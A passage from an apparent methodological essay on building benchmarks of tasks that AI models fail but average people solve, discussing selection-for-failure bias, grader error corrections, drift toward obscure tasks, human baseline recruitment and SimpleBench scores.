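The students wrote questions for frontier models to fail, yet GPT-5 answered correctly in 70.6% of text runs. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months before the students wrote their questions, so it can't have learned the answers from them, although it may have seen older puzzles that some students adapted.

Part of the explanation may be that the students tested their questions on models other than GPT-5. The developers say the students mainly wrote questions to challenge two frontier models but don't name them, and a question that defeats one model may be easy for another. The settings may also have differed. A student who types a question into a chat window may get a quick, wrong answer from a model that would have solved it with more time to reason. The cleaning could also have made some questions easier by fixing unclear wording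 that had caused models to fail.

Chance is another likely cause. A student who sees a wrong answer has good reason to submit the question, even if the model would have got it right on the next three attempts. The text scores are consistent with this, since GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the 108 questions at least once in four runs and failed only 19 every time. It failed 21 of the 43 image questions every time, so the students found lasting failures at a much higher rate with images than with text. Without a log of the original wrong answers and the models that gave them, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

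### Selection for failure

Selection for failure, which means keeping only tasks that some model got wrong, is common. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, excluded questions that models answered correctly. Kelly's team kept only tasks that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four runs.

A filter of the second kind keeps many tasks that models can do. Suppose that each of five models errs on 5% of runs, whatever the task, and that each gets four runs at every task. That makes 20 runs per task. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is

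1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Out of 100 candidate tasks, the writer would keep about 64, even though every model usually solves each one. The kept tasks are no harder than the discarded ones, but they look harder because their error rate is about 7.8% (0.05 / 0.64) on the runs used to choose them. On new runs, it would fall back to 5%.

This result assumes that failures are independent, which isn't fully true of real models. A model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and different models often share a weakness. At the other extreme, all five models might always fail the same 5% of tasks and always solve the rest. The filter would then keep 5 tasks in 100, and all of them would show a real weakness. The writer can't tell which situation applies from the number of kept tasks alone.

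A stricter filter helps. The table gives the chance that a task survives when one model gets four independent runs at it.

| Model's true error rate on the task | Kept if it fails at least 1 run | Kept if it fails at least 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 81.9% |

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on 900 candidate tasks and 80% on another 100. The loose filter keeps about 167 of the first group and nearly all of the second, so most of the tasks it keeps are ones the model nearly always solves. The strict filter keeps about 82 tasks, almost all from the second group. It loses about 18 tasks that the writer would have wanted, along with nearly all the tasks that the model fails only occasionally. People need to know about those occasional failures before relying on a model unattended, and a loose filter is better for finding them, provided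 that the kept tasks are then run many more times.

The remedy is to run the kept tasks again and report only the new runs. If the writer drops more tasks after seeing the new results, those results become part of the selection, and the remaining tasks need another set of runs. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in physics benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, they chose questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, but calculated its original scores from separate runs.

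Zhang and Long's reanalysis of SkillsBench shows how misleading results can be without this step. The benchmark measures whether written instructions called skills help coding agents. For each combination of task, model and harness, it had at most three runs with the skill and three without. Some skills seemed to do harm, so Zhang and Long tried a rule that withheld a skill where the agent already did well without it. On the existing runs, the rule raised scores by 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels so that no skill could have any effect, and the rule still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points. On runs that had not been used to decide which skills to withhold, there was no statistically significant gain.

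Keeping the tasks that models fail selects partly for bad luck, and ranking models by score has a similar problem. *SOTA or Luck?*, a 2026 paper on the winner's curse in leaderboards, points out that sorting by score selects for good luck as well as ability, even if the test is sound and no model has seen it before.

Retesting doesn't correct every effect of the filter. A task chosen because one model failed it may exploit a quirk of that model, whose error rate will then stay high on retesting while other models do fine. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a model's rank never improved when the filter used the same underlying model. A comparison between models is therefore fairer if none of them took part in the selection.

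TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has this problem. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that TruthfulQA's creators threw out draft questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without that filter. Related GPT-3 models did much better on the unfiltered questions. Nobody can repeat the selection because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available. This is a good reason to save models' replies as well as whether they were judged correct.

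Keeping only the tasks that models fail also narrows what the test covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this filtering can remove whole skills that a task requires if the model has already mastered them. If a model fails 60% of the remaining tasks, that isn't its failure rate on everyday tasks, and only the log of discarded tasks shows roughly how rare failures were among the tasks written.

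Faulty tasks are especially likely to survive the filter, because a model that answers correctly will fail whenever the answer key is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key and models consistently fail 50 of the sound ones, 20 of the 70 kept tasks are faulty, or 29%, compared with 2% of the candidates. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 computer tasks that no model had honestly passed and found that only 78 were probably sound and still unsolved. The others included 14 with broken reference solutions and 8 where technical faults had dominated the results.

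### When the grader is wrong

An automatic grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Rejecting correct answers is the more dangerous error in a search for tasks that models fail, because each wrongly rejected answer looks like a real failure.

Graders that compare text strictly tend to reject correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a grader requiring an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Checking only whether one answer contained the other cut the wrong rejections to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. Similarly, in one of the physics benchmarks that Ansari's team checked, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the same quantity written as √6P/18.

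The team had physicists review 152 apparent failures from three benchmarks built on public exercises and exams. The physicists attributed only four to the model, and the rest to the grader or to faults in the benchmark. This error rate doesn't apply to grading in general, because they saw only questions that the model had supposedly failed every time. A capable model fails few sound questions that consistently, so most of the questions in such a set are there because of errors in the grading or the benchmark.

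Language models are more flexible graders, but they don't all err in the same direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grades with human grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the model wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% when graded by the model and 72.0% when graded by people. *SLMJury* (2026) finds the opposite tendency in small models, where wrong acceptances made up roughly 60–65% of the three best graders' errors. The agreement figures for Blind-Spots-Bench imply that its grader also erred more often towards acceptance, wrongly accepting two of the 88 written answers and wrongly rejecting one.

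Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors change a score and how to correct it. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The expected score is then

score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

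Grading errors raise the measured score when accuracy is low, because there are many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and lower it when accuracy is high. For the written answers in Blind-Spots-Bench, q₁ is 46/47 and q₀ is 39/41. The correction raises GPT-5.5's score on the text questions only slightly, from 84.0% to 85.1%.

Grader error matters much more for a nearly perfect model. With the same grader, a model that is right 99% of the time would score about 97%, and about two thirds of its recorded failures would be the grader's errors. If the grader's errors are independent, a task that five models solve on all 20 runs still has a 35% chance of at least one recorded failure (1 − (46/47)^20). These results are rough because the wrong-rejection rate is based on a single case out of 47, but they show that 96.6% agreement isn't good enough for finding rare failures without a human check.

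Retesting removes only some of these errors. A language model used as a grader may mark the same answer differently each time, and a new run with new grading exposes this. But if the grader always rejects "four" because the reference answer is "4", the failure will recur in every retest and look like a lasting weakness in the model being tested.

Short answers with a fixed format prevent many such errors, and a person should read every failure before the task is kept. For larger collections, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes giving a language model the question, the official answer and several replies. The model flags questions that seem invalid or badly graded, and experts then review them. In a trial on 100 school mathematics problems, 98% of the flags were right. If a language model's marks count toward the final score, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge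 Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the grader's error rates, the number of answers used to estimate them, and whether the score includes a correction.

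## Why the tasks drift toward the obscure and the complex

Task writers drift toward obscure, long or tricky tasks as plain ones stop producing failures. A usable task has to be easy for ordinary people and hard for a frontier model, and its answer has to be beyond dispute. Each new model solves some of the tasks that used to meet all three requirements. Writers who still need a task that the model fails then have to give up one requirement, usually that the task be easy for people.

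As writers revise a task to make a model fail, it stops being easy for people before anything else goes wrong. Writers can see within seconds whether the model failed, but the chat window doesn't show whether an ordinary person could do the task, and they judge that poorly because they already know the answer. Each change is also small, such as a rarer word or one more condition, so the added difficulty is easy to miss. Blind-Spots-Bench collected questions from EPFL students, who had to propose ones that people find easy, but one of the questions still depends on Fermat's Last Theorem.

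A collection can drift toward obscure tasks even if its writer's habits stay the same. Suppose a writer tries 500 plain tasks and 500 obscure ones, and a model fails 1% of the plain tasks and 20% of the obscure ones. The writer keeps 5 plain tasks and 100 obscure ones, so 95% of the collection is obscure. If the next model fails only 0.2% and 10%, the same 1,000 tries yield 1 plain task and 50 obscure ones, and the obscure share rises to 98%. A writer who notices which tasks models fail will soon stop trying plain ones.

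Researchers saw this drift before ChatGPT came out in 2022. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote questions about a text, and the researchers accepted only those a model got wrong. These questions used more paraphrasing, comparisons, background knowledge and inferences that combine several facts than ordinary questions did. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found that using a stronger model to select questions leads to harder ones, though it compared only two models.

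Mathematics tests have drifted furthest toward the obscure and complex. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces them over about five years from grade-school arithmetic through competition and Olympiad problems to research questions that take experts days. Each generation of tests needed more specialised writers and took more work to check, and models mastered it sooner. An average adult could do most of the grade-school problems but almost none of the later ones.

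### Rare knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam was deliberately hard for people, but it shows what question writers resort to when they have to make every model fail. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 (19%) stumped the models. Expert reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so contributors had good reason to use whatever made the models fail.

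Asking about obscure facts was one way to write questions that the models failed. The rules allowed questions on highly specific topics, including trivia and local customs. One published example asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another, which Live Science quotes, asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Anyone can understand the question about Jason, and it takes little reasoning, but most people don't know the answer.

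An economist who contributed a question to Humanity's Last Exam found the models harder to stump than expected, partly because the exam used frontier models and the economist was used to free ones (Economist Writing Every Day, *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Often several models got a question wrong but one got it right, which disqualified the question.

The same account shows that the exam threw away the very tasks that this method looks for. The organisers excluded questions "easily answerable by everyday people", even if every model got them wrong. The economist's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of a whole number n is

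H(n) = 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × nⁿ

so H(4) = 1 × 4 × 27 × 256 = 27,648. Father or mother and son found fairly low numbers for which all the models gave wrong answers, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. A person with a calculator can work out a small hyperfactorial in a minute or two. The exam's difficult questions are therefore no evidence that easy failures had run out by then, because its organisers would have rejected them.

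In *Humanity's last exam*, the mathematician who blogs as cesaregardito describes how his questions became more obscure as the models kept solving them. In autumn 2024 he began with group theory questions that a good undergraduate could solve, and the models solved them. He then tried questions from his master's notes. Each question went first to three basic models and then to two advanced ones. The new questions often got past the basic models, but o1, one of the advanced models, usually solved them on its first try. Finally, he asked for calculations based on obscure theorems in modular representation theory, the subject of his PhD. The models still answered many of these correctly, but they failed on enough to give him some questions to submit.

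He stresses that the PhD material was less common than the master's material, but not necessarily harder. None of his questions on Galois theory, a standard part of advanced algebra, got through, although he had expected models to struggle with it. He thinks this is because the training data covers Galois theory well and his own field poorly. That fits what he saw, but he kept no record of the failed questions, so nobody can check how the success rate changed as the topics became rarer.

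Some facts that models often get wrong are familiar to many people. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models four-option quiz questions written for people. All 30 chose the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Far more people have seen the film than know the sphere's size, but reference works cover facts like the sphere's size more thoroughly.

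On the full French set of 8,640 questions, all 30 models missed the same 362, or 4.2%. One of these asks for the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, and another asks where a pigeon's uropygial gland is. If the models had guessed independently among four answers, they would all have missed only one or two questions in the whole set (a probability of 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%, per question), so chance doesn't explain the 362. Either the models tended to pick the same wrong answers or some of the answer keys are wrong. Mosolova and Seddah didn't check every question's facts themselves.

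We can also infer little about frontier models from this result. All 30 models were open-weight, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading systems are thought to be far larger. The models also had no internet access in the main test. With a search tool, one of the smaller models rose from 47% to 79%.

Anyone with the bottle in front of them can easily answer the beer question, but nearly everyone else would have to guess. Five French speakers answered questions on twelve of the quiz's 288 topics, though Belgian beer was not among them. On the six topics that models found hardest, which included French cheeses, these people beat the models' average. Their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to chance at every level. With only five people, this result is tentative but useful. A writer who wants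 to test knowledge should look for beginner questions on subjects that models know poorly, and should say whose common knowledge the task relies on, since a cheese question that is easy for people in Lyon may be impossible for people in Osaka.

### Long and many-step work

A model can fail a long task even when every step is simple. Suppose a person gets each step right 99.5% of the time and a model 99%, errors are independent, and one mistake spoils the result.

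| Steps | Person succeeds | Model succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 points |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 points |
| 200 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3 points |

The difference is too small to notice on a single step but large over 100 steps, so long tasks are good at exposing slight unreliability. But the person now fails about two times in five, so the task is no longer easy. Some puzzles reach this point quickly, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disc.

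Long tasks can stay easy if people rarely make mistakes on them, as with the lists of coloured words in the Stroop test. Such tasks take time and patience instead of skill. A writer who uses one should report how long it takes people along with the score, because "people can do this" means something different for ten seconds of work than for an hour.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), which gives advice on designing hard tasks, warns against asking for many small results instead of the solution to one substantial problem. More parts mean more chances to go wrong, even if no part is difficult. It recommends finding the few parts that cause the failures and asking whether the task could consist of those alone. This also helps in a search for easy tasks. If a model fails a 40-step task, the writer can find the step where it went wrong and make that a new task. If the model fails again, the writer has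 a short task that people may well find easy. If it succeeds, the difficulty came from the length of the original task, and the writer should report that.

### Epoch AI's argument for a new recipe

People who build difficult tests face the same shortage, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). Epoch AI argues that the usual recipe for a reasoning test is obsolete. That recipe has four elements: the tasks are text only, expert humans can do them within several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and the experts do better than AI. The main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long before models mastered it. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of the four elements.

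Epoch AI's recipe asks for experts, not average people, so giving up an element has different consequences for a writer of easy tasks.

| Element given up | Epoch AI's examples | Effect on a task for average people |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to a manual | Can stay easy, with a certain answer |
| Short working time | A long run of card games; writing a C compiler | Can stay easy if each step is simple, but takes longer |
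| Easy grading | Winning a short-story contest or a best-paper award | The answer is open to dispute |
| Human experts do better than AI | Unsolved mathematics problems | Nobody can do it yet |

Giving up easy grading can make sense for hard tests. Epoch AI points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that experts may disagree about the answers to the hardest test questions, so several qualified people may have to deliberate to settle on one. A task meant to show that AI fails at something easy needs an answer that isn't in dispute.

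Tasks that use pictures are the most promising way to avoid obscurity and complexity. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled all the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. The task looks suitable for ordinary people, since IKEA writes its manuals for customers with no training, and each answer is a step number that anyone can check.

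However, Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that the human baseline is weak, saying only that "light experiments" suggest people can do the task in well under half an hour. The note doesn't include how many people tried, whether they were like the general population, or what share of answers they got right. People do confuse similar screws and panels. If they got 90% right, the models would be far behind, but if they got 60% right, the task would be difficult for both. Half an hour is also much longer than the few seconds the mug question takes. The test covers one piece of furniture, and newer models have come out since May, so it's a good idea for a task but not an established model failure.

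Using pictures doesn't guarantee that tasks will be easy for people either. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), paid workers looked at a picture and tried to ask a question about it that an image model would get wrong. They could stop after ten unsuccessful questions, or skip a picture after three. Their screen included a magnifier for asking and answering more specific questions. A question that people need a magnifier to answer has drifted toward tiny details, just as quiz questions drift toward rare facts.

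Another way to make a task harder for models while keeping its rules simple is to make it interactive. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin tested AI agents on three popular games, including Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The results were mixed, and they conclude that the agents didn't learn from their mistakes. The scores are from early 2025 and out of date, but the format still has the advantage that a person can learn the rules in a minute.

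Even designers who try to keep tasks easy for people can end up making them harder. According to Willison, Kamradt contrasted the ARC-AGI puzzles with tests of "PhD++" skills. Yet the average person failed about a third of the puzzles in the second version.

### Trick wording

Some questions that models get wrong are hard for people too. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but calls it something of a trick question that people also get wrong. Such a question isn't a task that people do easily, though it may reveal something about how a model reads.

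The wording of the old question "How many months have 28 days?" also makes it harder for people and leaves its answer open to dispute. The intended answer is twelve, since every month has at least 28 days, but many people say one. They can defend that answer by saying they took the question to mean "exactly 28 days".

The question about walking or driving to a car wash is also a trap, but a fairer one, because its wording is plain and it exploits the model's habits. A writer can ask a few people to explain a question in their own words. If their explanations differ, the trap is in the wording.

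*Good Benchmarks* says this is a problem for hard tests too. It warns against making the instructions of a medium-difficulty task vague so that models fail more often, and gives relativity as an example of something that is hard without vague instructions. It also notes that fixing a bug sometimes makes a very hard task very easy, which means the bug was causing most of the failures. Marro and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because people will increasingly struggle to tell a real challenge from an ambiguous question.

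Fair questions that models fail seem to be getting scarce. In an essay, Epoch AI compares models' failures at common sense to human cognitive biases, in which people go wrong mostly because they don't think carefully. The writer's "personal sense" is that these failures are "getting harder to find", and Epoch AI also reports that models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a test of common sense. The writer designs tests for a living, so this impression deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement. Counting how many questions a writer has to try for each failure, and repeating the count with each new model, would show whether failures are becoming rarer and how fast.

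Epoch AI also suspects that the remaining failures matter little in practice, because a model that makes such a mistake in the middle of a larger job is likely to notice it. The essay gives no evidence for this. The claim is plausible for long jobs in which a mistake soon causes visible trouble, such as a program that won't run, but less so when somebody acts on a single answer from a model, because nothing reveals the mistake before they act.

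### The case for hard tasks

The drift is sometimes justified. If every frontier model solves nearly all the easy tasks, only harder ones can show which model is better or how quickly models are improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the length of the tasks that models can complete as an informative measure of progress. In one software evaluation it cites, models that succeeded half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but the measure still works if the test tasks get longer too. Hard tests can also help explain failures. Epoch AI points out that a system may fail at a practical job because it can't reason through a problem along the way, and a reasoning test can check for that.

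Presenting a hard task as an easy one can make a model seem worse than the average person when it is better. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it almost certainly beat the average person by a wide margin. Of the exam's questions, 76% require an exact answer that nobody is likely to guess, and the other 24% offer at least five choices, so someone who guessed every answer would score at most about 5% (0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048). An average person would probably do little better. The human score of around 90% that Live Science gives is for experts answering questions in their own fields.

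The exam's creators say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) adds that the exam is of almost no help to somebody choosing a model for writing or customer service, because mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions.

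If tests keep getting harder, people may eventually be unable to write the questions or check the answers. Marro and colleagues propose a way to keep testing models when that happens, and tried it on mathematics with eight models. One model writes a question and answers it, and the other models look for errors. If anyone finds a valid fault in the question or the answer, the question doesn't count for either side. Otherwise another model tries to answer it, and the model that wrote the question can challenge the reply by pointing to a specific error. Other models judge the challenge. People step in only if those judges disagree, and they only have to decide whether one step is wrong, without understanding the whole solution.

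The difficulty of a question then comes from the results. If β is the strength of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question, the chance of a successful answer is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

A model whose strength equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a stronger one succeeds more often. But θ measures difficulty only for models. The quiz results on French cheeses suggest that difficulty for people can be quite different, so a search for tasks that people find easy has to measure difficulty for people separately.

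### A check for drift

A writer can catch drift by recording four things for each new batch of tasks:

- **Time:** how long a typical person takes, measured on people who didn't help to write the tasks.
- **Knowledge:** everything a person needs to know beyond ordinary reading, counting and daily life.
- **Success:** the share of people who get the task right.
- **Steps:** how many separate things a person has to find, remember or work out.

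Writers should set the limits before the first batch of tasks. One set of limits comes from *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, a prediction market on whether top language models will still fail such a task at the end of 2026. A task qualifies if people can solve it with pen and paper and learn it in under 15 minutes. As a rule of thumb, a majority of literate people aged 12 to 70 should be able to solve it after an hour's training with an expert. These limits are clear but generous. Few people would call a task easy if only 51% could do it after an hour with an expert, and the rule relies on what somebody suspects people could do rather than on a test. For tasks like the mug question, a writer might require a success rate of at least 90% within one minute, with no special knowledge or training.

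This invented record shows what drift looks like.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Special knowledge | None | None | Rules of chess |
| People who succeed | 97% | 95% | 61% |
| Steps | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Runs that the model fails | 3% | 12% | 45% |

The writer got better at finding weaknesses only in the second batch, where the model fails four times as often as in the first and people do almost as well. In the third batch, people fail 39% of the time, nearly as often as the model, which the last row alone doesn't show. The writer can still publish the third batch as a set of hard tasks, but can't combine it with the first two and report one failure rate for "easy" tasks.

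All four entries are necessary because different entries reveal different kinds of drift. The beer question needs special knowledge, even though it takes seconds and has one step. Copying out a page of symbols takes many steps and a lot of time, but no special knowledge. A trick question takes little time, few steps and no special knowledge, so only the share of people who succeed reveals the problem, and the writer can't determine that share alone.

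## Checking that average people can do the task

Task writers tend to overestimate how well people will do on their tasks. In September 2024, the website of SimpleBench, a set of common-sense and trick questions, said that English-speaking people "can score 90%+". The site later reported a test on nine people, who averaged 83.7%. Academic comparisons may contain the same error. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examines a study in which language models seemed to understand simple statements less well than people do, and argues that the study overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

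A writer can measure this bias by recording, before anyone else sees a task, what share of people they expect to succeed, then comparing that with the actual result. If the writer predicts 95% for each of ten tasks and other people average 80%, the writer's next prediction needs to be lowered by a similar amount.

### Three claims about what people can do

A claim that humans can do a set of tasks may refer to the average person's score, the best person's score, or the share of tasks that at least one person solved. In this invented example, four people try five tasks.

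| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Person B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Person C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |
| Person D | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| People who succeed | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

The average person scored 50% and the best person scored 80%, but at least one person solved each task, so people together solved 100%. A model with a pass@1 of 70% would beat the average person but not the best person or the combined score. Only task 1 is clearly easy for people.

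Leaderboards don't always make clear whether a human score is an average. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% listed for humans on ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score, and the 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2 isn't an average either.

The share of tasks that at least one person solved is the human equivalent of pass@k, since one success among several attempts is enough. This share rises with the number of people who try, so comparing it with a model's pass@1 is unfair to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to justify any human score that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score.

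Asking for two successes instead of one helps less than it seems to. Suppose a task counts as human-solvable when at least two of nine people solve it, and only 30% of the population can solve a particular task. The chance that none of the nine solves it is 0.7^9, or about 4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 9(0.3)(0.7^8), or about 16%. The task therefore passes with probability

1 − 0.7^9 − 9(0.3)(0.7^8) ≈ 80%

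Most people would fail this task, yet it usually passes. A rule that requires eight successes gives very different results.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Passes if at least 2 of 9 succeed | Passes if at least 8 of 9 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 97% |

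The two-person rule also gets weaker as the group grows. With 30 people instead of nine, a task that only 10% of people can solve passes 82% of the time. The rule still helps show that a task is possible and that its answer key is probably right, because two people working separately seldom arrive at the same odd answer by accident.

Any rule like this also favors tasks where the people tested happened to do well, much as keeping only the tasks a model failed favors those where it was unlucky. If 30% of people can solve each task, the tasks that pass the two-of-nine rule will show an average success rate of about 35%. Only testing a new group of people on the tasks that pass gives an unbiased rate.

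Some definitions of "simple" are even looser. *SIMPLE*, a reasoning benchmark with 225 problems in its preliminary version, is designed so that at least 10% of high-school students should be able to solve each problem with pen and paper in an hour, which means a problem can qualify even if 90% of students fail it.

### Whom to recruit, and how many

To support a claim about the average person, the test group should include adults of different ages, occupations and levels of education. Colleagues and university students are easy to find, but they have more practice with test questions than most people, and regular participants on paid survey sites may too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The writer should also report who was excluded, such as colour-blind people from a test on coloured letters.

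The number of people needed depends on whether the claim is about one task or the average over many. A task that only 72% of people can solve still produces nine successes out of nine about 5% of the time (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05), so that result isn't conclusive. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that at least 90% of people can solve a task takes 29 successes out of 29, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If one person fails, it takes 45 out of 46.

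Recruiting 46 people to answer a ten-second question is cheap. A writer who has found five model failures can therefore test each one on that many people, but the same check on a benchmark with hundreds of questions requires thousands of answers.

A small pilot should come before the main test. The AI evaluation checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) puts piloting and calibrating the baselines before the evaluation. If the writer rewords a question because of the pilot, the pilot scores shouldn't count towards the baseline, because the pilot participants answered a different question.

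### Pay, time and equal conditions

Pay affects how hard people try. People paid a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by rushing. An hourly rate removes that incentive, and a small bonus for each correct answer gives people a reason to check their work. The bonus suits a claim about ability because it moves the result from what people normally do towards what they can do. But testing whether replacing a worker with a model would cause more mistakes requires people working under their usual conditions. *Evaluation Cards* also recommends reporting the ethical oversight of any study with human participants.

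Recording how long each person takes is better than imposing a short time limit. The recorded times show, for example, how many people succeed within one minute, and whether the others needed 70 seconds or ten minutes. A generous upper limit is still sensible, so that someone who takes a long break isn't counted as having worked the whole time.

People and models should get the same question, with the same picture at the same resolution. If people can enlarge the picture, the model needs a tool that does this too, or the writer has to report the difference. The same goes for paper, calculators and web searches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report what resources participants had and how their test differed from the model's. One answer per person corresponds to pass@1. If people get a second try after being told they were wrong, the model should too.

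Even when the instructions match word for word, a person remembers the previous questions, while a model starts each one in a new conversation. Somebody who has answered ten trick questions will look for the trick in the eleventh, which gives them an advantage over the model. To reduce this advantage, the writer can mix the trick questions with plain ones or give each person only one trick question.

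### Careless answers

Some participants click through without reading, and their answers lower the baseline. If a share c of the group guesses at random, a guess is right with probability g, and everyone else has an average score of θ, then the expected score is

score = (1 − c)θ + cg

Suppose 10% of the group guesses on a test with six options per question, and the others score 95%. The measured average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 16.7%, or about 87%. The tasks then look much harder for people than they are.

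It is fairer to exclude participants only for failing check questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as "Choose the third option here", than for scoring low overall. Excluding everybody with a low score also removes people who tried and failed, whom the baseline has to include. A random guesser has a one-in-six chance of passing one check question with six options, but only a 3% chance of passing two. The writer should set the exclusion rule before seeing any scores and report the average both with and without the excluded people.

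Making an honest mistake is different from not reading the question. A person who overlooks a mug makes the same kind of mistake as a model that overlooks one, and both should count.

Online participants may also give the questions to a chatbot, a risk that Belotti and colleagues studied. If models fail the task, copied answers would lower the human score and make the gap between people and models look smaller. Testing some people in person gives the writer a score to compare with the online results.

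### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* lists 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score (pass@1) is the average over these runs.

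*SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, reports that the nine people in the human baseline were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 random questions. That makes 225 human answers, or about one per question, compared with 1,065 from each model. Tabbit's account may not be exact, because nine people with 25 answers each could average 83.6% or 84.0% but not the reported 83.7%. Epoch AI confirms that people answered only some of the questions and calls the baseline provisional.

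The models took about two years to reach it.

| Date | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% (unverified) |
| | Nine people | 83.7% |

The November 2025 score comes from SimpleBench's leaderboard at the time. Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a June 2026 newsletter that Claude Fable was in the lead, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview just behind at 79.6%.

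By 21 November 2026, SimpleBench had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its title and the claim that people outperform every tested model. Its introduction still named Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%. That score is below the human average, so it can't explain the change. The change probably reflects the higher scores that Tabbit collected on 8 September, 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these figures against the original source, and neither site connects them with the crossed-out words.

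Whether those models really beat the average person depends on how precise the 83.7% is. If the nine people were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for their average is

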